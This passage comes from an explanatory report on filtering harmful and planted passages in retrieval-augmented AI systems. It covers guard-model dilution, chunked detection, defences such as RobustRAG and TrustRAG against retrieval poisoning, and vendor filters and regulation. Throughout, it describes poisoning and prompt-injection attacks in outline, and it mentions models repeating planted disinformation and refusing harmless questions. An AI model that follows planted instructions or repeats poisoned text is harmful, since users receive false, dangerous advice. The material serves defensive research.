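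One planted source affected an answer without fully controlling it. Pro-Russian websites and state media had circulated a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. When asked about the claim, Meta AI attributed it to a report that *Le Point* had never published. The sixth paragraph of the response added that no official confirmation could be found. NPR did not count this as a successful debunk, though a reader who got that far would have had some warning.

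It is not known whether Meta AI retrieved the video, an article about it or a post that repeated it, or how many reliable pages were in the prompt. Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have misled the model. The difference could also arise because stories with little reliable coverage are harder to debunk and searches about them are more likely to return state media.

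Microsoft replied that its answers were grounded in search results. After NPR sent it the failed queries, they stopped producing summaries. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context, but said it had updated some of its responses. DuckDuckGo made a similar objection and said that it fixes errors continuously. Fixing a reported query may leave similar queries unchanged, as happened with the reworded liver searches.

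### No common denominator

These failure rates cannot be combined into an estimate of how often an ordinary user receives a harmful answer. For a search engine, that probability is

P(harmful answer) = P(summary appears) × P(harmful answer | summary appears)

and both factors depend on the question. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the HealthBench questions, but for only 26.6% of the 278 health queries that Xu and colleagues took from Google's trending searches. The 22.2% rate of harmful claims applies to questions for which physicians had a particular error in mind. Nobody has published the equivalent rate for ordinary health searches.

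In 2024, Google reported finding violations of its content policies on fewer than one in every seven million unique queries that produced an overview. The rate of harmful claims in the 2026 health audit is more than 1.5 million times higher, mainly because the two figures measure different things. Google counted only the overviews it found that broke its rules on harmful or obscene content, and a liver-test range without context might not break those rules. Counting unique queries also gives a question asked once the same weight as one asked a million times.

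Press reports are also biased towards answers that look ridiculous, because people share those. Advice to put glue on pizza is obviously wrong, but most readers would have no reason to screenshot calmly worded advice about stopping heart tablets. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when such advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. A lack of documented injuries is therefore only weak evidence that few have occurred.

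Operators could settle many of these questions by saving the full prompt, retrieved passages included, for each disputed answer and letting independent researchers rerun it without the suspect passage.

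## Filtering passages before the model answers: designs, tests and costs

A filter between the retriever and the model can remove the advice about heart tablets before it affects the answer. How well the filter works and how much good text it also removes depend on where the system checks, how much text it checks at once, how suspicious the text must look to be flagged, and what the system does with a flagged passage.

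### Four choices in a filtering policy

There are four places to check. If the system checks passages when it stores them, one check serves every later question. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) filters the collection in this way, before the retriever picks its k passages. This suits a company handbook but not a live web search, and the check cannot take the question into account. Checking after retrieval solves both problems, but the user has to wait while the guard works through k passages. A single check on the packed prompt is simpler but much weaker, because dilution hides the harmful part. The system can also check the finished answer. (A survey of defences, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), adds a traceback stage, which comes after the answer.)

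A guard can check text one sentence, passage or fixed-length chunk at a time, or check the whole prompt at once. Harmful text makes up a larger share of a smaller unit, but smaller units also remove context. For example, "Stop your tablets once you feel well" is dangerous as advice but useful in a list of common mistakes, and a guard that receives only that sentence cannot distinguish the two uses.

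The threshold sets how suspicious a passage must look before the guard flags it. Suppose a guard estimates that a passage is harmful with probability s. If keeping a harmful passage costs C_miss and removing a harmless one costs C_loss, removal is the cheaper choice when

s × C_miss > (1 − s) × C_loss, or s > C_loss / (C_loss + C_miss)

If missing a harmful passage is 19 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the system should remove any passage with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. Guard scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so a builder has to tune the threshold on labelled passages.

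The choice of threshold strongly affected the results for Qwen3Guard, one of the guards that Chen and colleagues tested. On texts of about 250 words, treating its "controversial" verdict as safe rather than unsafe lowered unsafe recall from 87.9% to 56.5% and the false-positive rate from 15.3% to 3.6%.

The system can drop a flagged passage, replace it with the next one in the ranking, keep it with a warning label, send it to a human reviewer or refuse to answer. Human review is practical when documents are added to the store, but usually too slow once a user is waiting. A label keeps the information but works only if the warning changes how the model uses the passage.

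Keeping a harmful passage can itself cause over-blocking, because harmful text made models refuse harmless questions in tests by Maskey and colleagues. Filtering out that passage could therefore prevent a needless refusal, but a filter that drops the wrong passage could remove a fact the user needed.

### Chunked detection

Chen and colleagues propose a simple remedy for dilution, which they call chunked detection:

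1. Cut the input into consecutive chunks of W words, without overlap. An input of L words gives N = ⌈L / W⌉ chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up.
2. Run the guard on each chunk separately.
3. Label the whole input unsafe if the guard flags at least one chunk.

They tested chunks of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words. In the heart-medication example, the 6,000 retrieved words make 24 chunks of up to 256 words. If the 60 words of bad advice fall inside one full chunk, that advice makes up 23% of the text the guard receives, compared with 1% of the full text.

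Splitting the text into chunks sharply improved detection on long inputs. At 32,000 words, using 256-word chunks raised the average F1 for unsafe text across six guards from 40.2% to 78.1%. On 250-word inputs, where there was little dilution, the guards scored 82.7% without chunking, and every chunk size did slightly worse.

Combining the verdicts as in step 3 makes sense when a system must accept or block an input as a whole. A RAG system can keep the verdicts separate and remove only the flagged chunks, so that a false alarm discards 256 words instead of the entire prompt. Chen and colleagues measured only the combined verdict.

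### Attention sharpening and length-based routing

The second remedy leaves the text whole and changes how the guard processes it. It makes the attention heads that most consistently favour unsafe text, described earlier, more selective. A head turns each token's score z into an attention weight proportional to e^(z/τ), where τ, the temperature, is normally 1. Lowering τ widens the gap between the weights of high-scoring and low-scoring tokens.

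The earlier toy model, in which each harmful word drew 20 times the attention of a harmless one, shows the effect. Setting τ to 0.5 squares that ratio to 400, which raises the combined share of the 60 harmful words from 17% to

(400 × 60) / (400 × 60 + 5,940) ≈ 80%

The method changes only 1 to 10% of a real guard's heads, so the actual effect is smaller. At 32,000 words, the best setting raised average F1 from 40.2% to 56.2%, well below what chunking achieved. The method also requires access to the guard's internals, so it can't be used on guards available only as an online service.

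No single setting was best at every length, so Chen and colleagues built a routing table for each guard and each remedy. The table lists the setting that scored best on their development data for each of eight length ranges, with separate entries for requests and chatbot replies. One of the options is to change nothing. In use, the guard first checks the whole input. If the output is "unsafe", that verdict stands. Otherwise, the system looks up the input's length and type and runs the listed setting.

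### Gains, tokens and false alarms

The table gives averages for six guards with routing. The score combines F1 on three test sets with unsafe recall on two sets that contain only attacks.

| | Unmodified guard | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, five test sets | 61.8% | 83.6% | 74.3% |
| False-positive rate, SafetyNIAH | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed, 250-word input | 1× | 1.44× | 1.48× |
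| Tokens processed, 32,000-word input | 1× | 2.94× | 1.76× |

The 22% and 13% gains the paper reports are percentage points. Indiscriminate flagging does not explain them, because a filter that flagged everything would score perfectly only on the two attack-only sets, and chunking raised scores about as much on the other three. The benefit depended heavily on the guard, with chunking adding 40 points for both NemotronGuard models and nothing for PolyGuard, which already handled long text fairly well.

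The main drawback of chunking is its false-positive rate. If 1% of long inputs contained something harmful, a rate of 29.4% would mean that only about 3% of flagged inputs were harmful, even if the filter caught every harmful one.

On the other two sets that include safe text, sharpening lowered the false-positive rate by 6 and 9 points. The scoring counts safe text as a false positive when the guard gives no valid verdict. Routing never cancels an "unsafe" verdict, so the improvement must come from inputs on which the unmodified guard gave no valid verdict.

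False alarms add up across chunks, as they do across passages. The next table shows the false-positive rate for chunking without routing, with the number of chunks in parentheses.

| Input length | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 21.8% (4) | 17.8% (2) | 14.2% (1) | 14.2% (1) |
| 4,000 words | 44.3% (64) | 35.2% (32) | 27.8% (16) | 22.2% (8) |
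| 32,000 words | 75.5% (512) | 57.7% (256) | 45.4% (128) | 34.9% (64) |

If errors are independent, a false alarm in about one of every 280 added 256-word chunks is enough to produce the rise from 14.2% to 45.4%. Ordinary web pages would probably trigger more false alarms than SafetyNIAH's pre-screened filler.

### Harm that crosses a boundary

Splitting text into fixed-length chunks can divide a harmful passage between two chunks. If a passage of h words starts at a random place and each chunk is W words long, the chance of a split is (h − 1) / W, as long as h is no greater than W. For the 60 words about heart tablets, the chance is 12% with 512-word chunks, 23% with 256-word chunks and 92% with 64-word chunks.

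A guard can still detect some harmful passages after they are split, since either half may be enough. Many of the unsafe texts in SafetyNIAH are longer than 64 words, so the smallest chunks split them, but average F1 at 32,000 words was only two points lower with 64-word chunks than with 256-word ones. Openly dangerous text may be easier to detect after splitting than false advice, where, for example, one sentence names a medicine and the next tells the reader to stop taking it.

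Overlapping chunks solve the problem for short harmful stretches. If neighbouring chunks share at least h − 1 words, every harmful stretch of h words lies entirely inside at least one chunk. With 256-word chunks that overlap by 60 words, the heart-medication example needs 31 chunks instead of 24. With 64-word chunks, the same protection would require a new chunk every five words. Overlap also gives the guard more chances to raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues did not test overlapping chunks.

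The passages in a RAG system are natural chunks, and some builders already let them overlap. A filter can also fetch neighbouring text from the original document, so that the guard receives a warning that the splitter cut off from the passage.

No amount of overlap helps when the harm depends on two separate passages, such as one that lists a dangerous mixture's ingredients and another that gives the proportions. An attacker could exploit this. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a paper on a defence for web search, gives the example of a passage with instructions to produce one output if it is the only document and a different output otherwise. A check on the packed prompt covers such combinations, which is a reason to keep it despite its weakness on long text.

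### The arithmetic of a passage filter

To illustrate a filter's effect, suppose a system retrieves k = 20 passages, 1% of the candidates are harmful, and the draws are independent. Suppose also that a guard checks each passage separately, with a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The recall is Chen and colleagues' average for unsafe text in 250-word inputs, and the 2% is an optimistic guess.

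Without a filter, the chance that at least one harmful passage enters the prompt is 18.2%. With the filter, a given place in the ranking holds a harmful passage that the guard misses with probability 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0024, so the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0024)^20 ≈ 4.7%

The probability that a passage is harmful and the guard drops it is 0.01 × 0.76 = 0.0076. The probability that a passage is harmless and the guard drops it is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. About 72% of the passages the guard drops are therefore harmless (0.0198 / 0.0274).

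Whether this is acceptable depends on what the system does after a flag. If it drops flagged passages, it loses 2% of the clean ones, or fewer than one passage in every two prompts. If it refuses to answer whenever the guard flags anything, it blocks 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, of entirely clean prompts. Replacing dropped passages with the next ones in the ranking keeps the prompt full and raises the remaining exposure only slightly, to 4.8%.

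Measured false-positive rates are much worse than 2%. The table repeats the calculation with two rates from SafetyNIAH's 250-word inputs.

| Recall and false-positive rate | Prompts still exposed | Harmless share of dropped passages | Clean prompts blocked if any flag means refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% and 2% (assumed) | 4.7% | 72% | 33% |
| 66.1% and 7.9% (Llama Guard 3) | 6.6% | 92% | 81% |
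| 76% and 14.2% (average guards) | 4.7% | 95% | 95% |

These rates may be too pessimistic for ordinary passages, because some of the safe texts in SafetyNIAH come from collections designed to look suspicious.

Losing a small share of clean passages matters more when an answer needs several of them. If a question depends on four facts and each appears in only one passage, a filter with a 2% false-positive rate removes at least one fact 8% of the time, and a filter with a 14.2% rate does so 46% of the time.

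Recall could also be much lower for calmly worded medical falsehoods. At 10%, filtering would reduce exposure only from 18.2% to 16.5%.

Errors also cluster by subject. A guard that reacts to words about drugs or self-harm may flag half the passages for one medical question and none for a hundred questions about gardening. Even with an average error rate of 2%, it could block far too many passages for the people who most need a careful answer.

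### Fewer passages and safer rankings

Retrieving fewer passages also lowers exposure, and requires no guard. With the same 1% of harmful candidates, cutting k from 20 to 5 reduces the chance of retrieving at least one harmful passage from 18.2% to 4.9%, nearly the same as the assumed filter achieves at k = 20. But having fewer passages makes it harder to answer questions that need several facts, as in the news-article pilot.

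Retrieving fewer passages (a smaller k) is a poor defence against planted text, because planted text tends to rank near the top. It can also remove the accurate passages that would contradict a false one.

A system can instead rank passages by safety as well as relevance. *RAGuard* (2026) trains a retriever to move malicious passages down the list, then applies a separate filter to the passages that remain. On a medical collection, attacks succeeded about as often with this retriever as with an ordinary one, but overall retrieval quality was too low for the paper to draw a strong conclusion.

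A system can rank passages by the reputation of their source instead of judging the text itself. A health service could place official guidance above forum posts, for instance. This would not help in a data void, where no trusted source covers the question. An attacker may also be able to fake signs of reliability. For this reason, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) do not rely on search rank or publication date in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*.

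### Answering from each passage separately

The RobustRAG defence prevents one bad passage from influencing how the model uses the others. It gives the model the passages one at a time or in small groups, collects a separate answer for each passage or group, and combines the answers in one of two ways.

The keyword method extracts the important words from every answer and counts each word at most once per answer, so a planted passage that repeats a false name many times adds only one to that name's count. The model then writes a final response from the words that appear in enough answers, without the passages.

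The decoding method combines the answers as the model generates each token. The model uses each passage separately to assign a probability to every possible next token, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. Suppose nine clean passages give the leading token a total of 6 and its closest rival a total of 3. A planted passage can add at most 1 to the rival's total, because no probability exceeds 1, so the leading token still has the highest total. In general, k′ planted passages cannot change the choice if the leader is ahead by more than k′.

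Xiang and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes. They used the top ten Google results for 100 questions from each question set and assumed that one of the ten passages was malicious. With two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, they could guarantee a correct answer for 26 to 38% of short-answer questions and 69 to 71% of multiple-choice ones. Accuracy against actual attacks was higher. On one short-answer set, planted instructions reduced Mistral's accuracy to 5% without the keyword method, compared with 72% with it.

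Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost on clean passages. Xiang and colleagues report a loss of at most 7 points on short-answer questions. Grouping passages in threes eliminated this loss but weakened the guarantees. Losses were larger when the models wrote short biographies, where Mistral's quality score fell from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested RobustRAG's keyword method with three newer models and found that it lowered scores on clean questions by 7 to 31 points. GPT-4o scored 45 to 56% with the method, below the 64 to 80% it scored without any retrieved documents.

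Differences in the questions probably explain some of the gap. One of the three sets in the newer test is HotpotQA, where questions require connecting facts from two articles, and a model that receives one article at a time cannot do this. That does not explain the 31-point loss, which occurred on Natural Questions. The two groups also used different models and different retrieved documents. Zhou and colleagues were also comparing a rival method with their own, possibly using settings that did not suit the rival.

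RobustRAG also fails when sound evidence is scarce. Xiang and colleagues note that the task is feasible only when useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones, and their guarantees fell to zero with five bad passages out of ten. If the bad passage about heart tablets is the only one that addresses stopping them, the model would answer "I don't know" from each of the other 19, so no other answer could outvote the bad one.

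### Filters for planted text

TrustRAG tries to handle cases where most passages are planted. It relies on the fact that when an attacker generates several passages for the same question and false answer, the passages' embeddings tend to lie close together.

The first stage divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a suspiciously tight one. Before removing a cluster, it measures how many word sequences the passages share, to avoid discarding clean passages that are close to a single planted one. In the second stage, the model generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

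The table shows results from Zhou and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, under the PoisonedRAG attack. The planted shares correspond to one in five and four in five passages. InstructRAG has the model explain how each document relates to the answer. Astute RAG, like TrustRAG, compares the documents with the model's own knowledge.

| System | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success, 20% planted | Attack success, 80% planted | Running time |
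|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 71% | 73% | 98% | 1× |
| RobustRAG | 61% | 27% | 75% | 11.7× |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 37% | 56% | 1.4× |
| Astute RAG | 75% | 11% | 24% | 1.9× |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 82% | 9% | 1% | 2.2× |

Clustering, the first stage, did little on its own against a single planted passage, since one passage cannot form a cluster. The attack still succeeded on 50% of questions after this stage, and the second stage reduced that to 9%. Clustering also removed some useful text, which lowered accuracy by up to 6 points when there was no attack, depending on the model and question set. With both stages, accuracy never fell below that of plain RAG.

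This apparent lack of a downside depends on the questions. Llama-3.1-8B could answer 70% of the Natural Questions items without documents, so its own knowledge was a good guide to which passages were false. A model has no such knowledge of a firm's private files or of a drug warning issued last week, so it might reject a correct passage that contradicts its outdated information. Clustering might also reject correct passages, such as nearly identical leaflets from several hospitals, because they look like a coordinated attack.

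InstructRAG's results are also relevant to labelling passages instead of removing them. Asking a model to reason about each document did not reliably protect it. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, attacks using one planted passage succeeded 63% of the time under InstructRAG and 48% under plain RAG.

Another type of filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Zhou and colleagues found that the perplexities of clean and planted passages overlap too much for perplexity alone to separate them. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) refines this method by splitting each text in two, measuring the perplexity of each part and checking for similar texts.

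*RAGuard*'s second filter instead tests how much each passage changes the answer. This takes k + 1 model runs per question for k passages, or 21 runs for 20 passages. On Natural Questions, it stopped every measured attack and kept retrieval quality within 0.03 of its level on a clean collection. The paper has not yet compared it with standard attacks or other recent defences. It also warns that the filter may flag harmless passages that are opinionated or unusual. A correct passage could also be flagged if it were the only one to answer the question, because removing it would change the answer completely.

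*ReliabilityRAG* looks for passages that contradict one another, using a model trained to compare pairs of sentences. According to the paper, such models may struggle with long answers that make many claims.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) still uses RobustRAG, InstructRAG, Astute RAG and TrustRAG as baselines, and *GuardRAG* (2026) tests another post-retrieval filter, again on public question-answering sets. Success is easy to measure on these sets because each question has a known answer. But a filter may perform differently on bad medical advice written in good faith than on the false names and dates these sets test.

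### Unsafe answers that passage filters cannot prevent

In the formula r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q), a passage filter changes only D_k, the retrieved passages, and not the model G. Even if the filter removed every passage, the model could still answer a harmful request from what it learned in training. In the Bloomberg tests, most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after it was given safe passages, so removing only the unsafe passages would not have prevented them.

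A check on the finished answer covers harmful content from any source and can catch bad advice that a passage filter missed. Dilution is less of a problem because answers are short. If the model repeats the heart-tablet advice in a 20-word sentence within a 150-word answer, the advice makes up 13% of the answer, compared with 1% of the retrieved text.

The guard should usually receive only the question and the answer, because She and colleagues found that adding the retrieved documents tends to make its verdicts worse. In their tests, how often the verdicts changed also depended on which model wrote the answers. Answers from Gemma-7B led to the fewest changed verdicts with Llama Guard 4 but the most with GPT-oss-20B, so a builder should test a guard on answers from the model the system will use.

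The system also needs a rule for missing verdicts. When She and colleagues set GPT-oss-20B to reason at length, in about 20% of cases it used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend combining several measures where the risk justifies them, including a curated collection, safety instructions in the prompt, and filters on requests, passages and answers. They also advise keeping suitable human oversight and using more than one safety judge, because judges disagree.

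Combining checks helps less when they miss the same text. Suppose the assumed passage filter leaves 4.7% of prompts exposed, the model repeats the harmful content half the time, and an answer check catches 76% of those answers. If the two checks fail independently, about 0.6% of answers would be harmful, compared with 2.3% without the answer check. But if the same guard performs both checks and misses the advice about heart tablets in the passage because it sounds reasonable, it will probably miss it again in the answer.

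## Filtering rules in products and official guidance

Companies that sell AI services usually offer safety filters with them. In Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, these filters apply only to the user's input and the generated response, according to *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Developers might wrongly assume that the filters also check the passages the system retrieves. The advice about heart tablets would reach the model unfiltered, and only the check on the response could keep it from the patient.

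### What four products check

The table compares Bedrock with three other products. Azure AI Content Safety is Microsoft's filter, Model Armor is Google's, and NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that developers use to build their own checks.

| Product | Does it check retrieved passages? | Harms covered | Length limit | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | For planted instructions, if the developer turns this on; for other harms, depending on the setup | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, planted instructions | 10,000 characters per call to the separate service | The built-in filter blocks the prompt or answer |
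| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Not in its standard retrieval service | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | A cap on the amount of text checked per second | A preset message replaces the answer |
| Google Model Armor | Only if the application submits them | Hate, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, prompt injection, malicious links, private data | A token limit for each filter | The application receives a verdict, or the service blocks the text, depending on the setup |
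| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Yes, if the developer adds a "retrieval rail" | Whatever the chosen checks cover | Depends on the model that does the checking | The rail can reject or edit a passage |

NeMo's retrieval rails come closest to the passage filters described in the previous section, because they can remove one passage and keep the rest. The toolkit lets developers add a check, but they have to choose a detector that recognises the harm.

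None of the four has a standard category for calm, false medical advice.

### Bedrock's options

AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* lists a guardrail among several optional settings that a developer can add in Bedrock, and gives five passages as the default maximum for a search. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, when a guardrail flags the user's input, Bedrock discards the model's output and returns a message that the developer wrote in advance. Bedrock does the same with a flagged answer, although the guardrail can instead mask private details and let the rest through.

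A developer who writes the prompt directly, instead of using the standard retrieval service, has more control over what the guardrail checks. The developer can tag parts of the prompt so that the guardrail processes only those parts, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. AWS suggests that RAG applications may need to check only the user's message, not the search results. That avoids false alarms from long documents, but it also lets any harmful passage through. Developers could instead tag the retrieved passages.

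Developers can also send each passage to the guardrail separately, since AWS offers a call that runs the checks without running a model. This avoids dilution but uses many calls. AWS's *Quotas* gives a default limit of 1,500 calls a minute per account and region for a related call, InvokeGuardrailChecks. With 20 passages per question and one call per passage, that limit allows 75 questions a minute.

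The Bedrock categories listed in AWS's *Create your guardrail* would probably not cover the advice about heart tablets. Developers can also define "denied topics", and one about stopping prescribed medicine might catch the advice if the model repeated it. But it might also block a patient who asks whether stopping is safe and needs a good answer.

AWS also publishes a design, *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock*, that checks documents before adding them to the searchable collection. The system moves documents with a severity score of 3 or more to a quarantine folder and adds only the rest. The design is for sensitive data, but a developer could use the same arrangement to hold back documents that a guard model flags as harmful.

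### Azure's built-in filter

Microsoft builds its filter into the OpenAI models it hosts. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter grades the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. By default, it blocks text of medium severity or above in both prompts and answers.

Whether the filter treats retrieved passages as part of the "prompt" seems to depend on where the developer puts them. Microsoft's documentation for the older version of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, describes applying the four categories to the latest user message. For text the developer has tagged as a document, it lists only a check for planted instructions and a check that the answer matches the documents. One example puts the document inside the user's message, where the four categories might also apply. Another puts it in the system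 message, which holds the developer's instructions and which the four categories apparently would not cover. A developer can test this by putting an openly abusive sentence in a passage and seeing whether the filter flags it.

Microsoft's published default settings include a check for users who try to manipulate the model, but none for instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft says developers who add the document check can have it block the text or only record a warning.

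Microsoft also offers a defence called Spotlighting, likewise off by default, which rewrites documents in base-64, an encoding that represents text as letters, digits and symbols. The unusual format is a signal for the model to treat the document as less trustworthy than the instructions. Base-64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the 20 passages in the running example would grow by about a third. Spotlighting is meant to stop a model from following commands in a document, but the model could still rely on a false statement in it.

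For agents, Microsoft has a preview feature that scans what a tool returns. It could check retrieved text for all four harm categories, but only if the developer selects tool output for scanning and the tool supports it. Microsoft lists Azure AI Search and Bing among the supported tools. An agent's own guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model, so an incomplete custom guardrail can remove protection that the model had. According to Microsoft, the agent stops altogether when the scan detects planted instructions, so a single search result containing them could end the whole task.

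According to Microsoft's descriptions, the "Low" severity setting flags everything from low severity upwards, while "High" flags only the worst text. Yet Microsoft labels "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, so an administrator who chose "High" for extra safety would get the weakest filter.

According to Microsoft, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error message indicating this. An application that ignores the message will treat unchecked text as if it had passed.

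### The running example and a 10,000-character limit

Developers can also send text directly to Azure AI Content Safety, which limits its length. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the default maximum for the harm categories is 10,000 characters, and developers should split longer text. Prompt Shields, the check for manipulation, accepts up to five documents with a combined 10,000 characters. The page appears to date from 2024, so these limits may have changed. TrueFoundry, which sells software that connects applications to AI services, gives the same limit for Prompt Shields and says that longer prompts fail unless the developer splits them.

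At about six characters a word, including spaces, each 300-word passage on heart medication has about 1,800 characters, and all 20 together have about 36,000. Five passages fit in one Prompt Shields call. If a developer submitted only the top five, the check would miss everything ranked lower, including the bad advice in the twentieth passage. A harmful passage equally likely to appear at any rank would have a 25% chance of being checked.

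Submitting all 20 at once would probably return an error, since Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists text over the length limit as a cause of failed requests. The application could then split the text and try again, refuse to answer, or carry on as though the check had found nothing.

Splitting the passages into four groups of five would cover all the text in four calls. Sending each passage alone would reduce dilution but take twenty calls. At the documented limit of 1,000 calls every ten seconds, the service could handle 250 such questions with the first method or 50 with the second.

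Even if the filter checked every passage, it would probably not flag this advice, because the text is not hateful, sexual or violent and does not encourage deliberate self-harm. Microsoft's self-harm scale places even instructions for "drastic and unhealthy weight loss" at low severity, which is below the default threshold, so the filter lets them through by default.

Prompt Shields is also poorly suited to filtering harmful passages. Microsoft describes a healthcare provider using it to screen medical documents for misleading content, but the document attacks Microsoft lists are all attempts to command or manipulate the model, for example to steal data or spread malware. A sentence telling a patient to stop taking tablets gives the model no command, so it doesn't match any of the listed attacks.

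The check that compares an answer with its sources accepts 55,000 characters of source text, enough for all 20 passages. The check could still let the bad advice through, because a retrieved passage supports it.

### Advice and binding duties

Official guidance on generative AI gives more attention to planted instructions than to false or abusive passages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile in July 2024 as a companion to its general AI risk framework. The profile describes attackers who place instructions in data that a system is likely to retrieve. It also suggests verifying the sources and citations in a system's outputs before and after the system's release. The profile is voluntary and sets no minimum recall for filters or maximum length for the text they check.

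OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is more specific about retrieval. The 2025 edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications recommends keeping untrusted content separate from the user's instructions and labelling it clearly. Another entry, on the embedding stores used in dense retrieval, advises developers to accept data only from trusted sources, check for hidden text and poisoned material, and log what the system retrieves. Such logs would also help settle disputes like those over AI Overviews. OWASP's list is also advisory, though a customer can write it into a contract.

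In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. It advised designing systems so that a successful attack can do little damage. For example, an assistant that reads web pages could be denied permission to send emails. This restriction protects against an instruction to leak a patient's records by email, but not against false advice that the assistant repeats.

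Binding rules more often govern the answer a system gives than the passages it retrieves, and many apply regardless of the technology used. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members in June 2024 that its existing rules cover generative AI. Its Rule 2210 prohibits false or misleading statements to the public and requires communications to be fair and balanced. If a brokerage's chatbot retrieved a forum post promising that a fund cannot lose money and repeated the promise to a customer, the firm could be in breach, even though the rule does not require it to filter retrieved passages.

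Britain's Financial Conduct Authority took a similar position in September 2025, saying it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The German judgment against Google over false AI Overviews also concerned the answers the public received.

A firm can therefore follow every voluntary recommendation and still be liable for its system's answers to customers. In principle, it could also meet its legal duties without a passage filter if its other controls kept bad answers from reaching them.

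### Harms that general categories miss in finance

Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg argue in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) that general safety categories are too narrow for a regulated industry. Research on AI safety focuses on toxicity, bias and similar problems in chatbots for the general public. A financial firm must also follow laws and internal policies about what it may tell whom.

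They propose a set of risk categories for financial services. Besides familiar problems, it includes disclosing confidential information, false accounts of events, a lack of impartiality and financial misconduct. A few invented passages show why a general filter would struggle with these:

- A memo about an unannounced merger is accurate and polite, but repeating it to a trader could contribute to insider trading.
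- A blog post urging readers to buy one company's shares is ordinary opinion on the blog, but may become improper investment advice when a broker's assistant repeats it.
- A false report that a bank has stopped withdrawals contains no abuse or dangerous instructions, yet could start a panic.

In the first two cases, the harm depends on who receives the information and who appears to be giving it. A guard model that checks only the passage can't take either into account. Access controls would handle the merger memo better than a text filter, because the retriever would never return it to someone without permission to read it.

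Gehrmann and colleagues tested existing open-source guardrails on examples from people who were deliberately trying to produce these failures. The guardrails missed most of the risks, which is not very surprising, since their makers trained them on other definitions of harm. A good score on a general safety test is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail will work in a bank.

Guard models can miss even openly criminal financial content, as ShieldGemma did in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, and a biased recommendation is probably harder to recognise.

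Bloomberg's categories reflect its business of selling information and software to financial firms, so a retail bank or an insurer would need to adapt them. The broader argument also applies outside finance. For example, a hospital could define a category for advice that contradicts a patient's prescription, then measure how well a guard detects such advice in the hospital's own documents.

### People who need to read harmful text

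Some people need to retrieve harmful text for their work. A content moderator may search for earlier posts by a user accused of making threats. A security analyst may look for reports on new malware, and a poisons specialist may need the exact lethal dose of a chemical. If a filter removed every harmful passage, the moderator's search might return almost nothing, and the specialist could lose the dose figure needed to treat a patient.

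Microsoft's default filter setting could block a history article. It blocks text of medium severity, and Microsoft gives that rating to references to genocide, mass shootings and terrorist groups even when the text does not endorse them. Microsoft also classes violence-related terms in historical and educational contexts as safe, so it is unclear how the filter would grade a particular history article. Mendu and colleagues would class such an article as topical rather than toxic.

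Microsoft recommends tailoring guardrails to each agent instead of applying one default. For a professional tool, that could mean a higher threshold for violence, or a warning beside the passage instead of its removal. But Microsoft says its guardrails can flag text without blocking it only for models, not for agents, and that only approved customers can turn off a content category completely. A team building an agent for security analysts might have to apply for an exemption or use a different filter.

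Microsoft also suggests exempting trusted sources from the check for planted instructions when false alarms are a problem. This is reasonable for a reviewed library of medical guidelines but riskier for a company mailbox, because strangers can write to it even though the company controls it.

An exception for professional users can be limited to those users and to specific things the model does. A pharmacist preparing a leaflet about dangerous myths needs to find the claim that patients can stop their heart tablets once they feel well. The system could show the pharmacist the original passage, with its source and a warning, and still keep it out of answers to patients. A security analyst needs to read the hidden instructions in a malicious email, but the assistant summarising that email doesn't need permission to carry them out.
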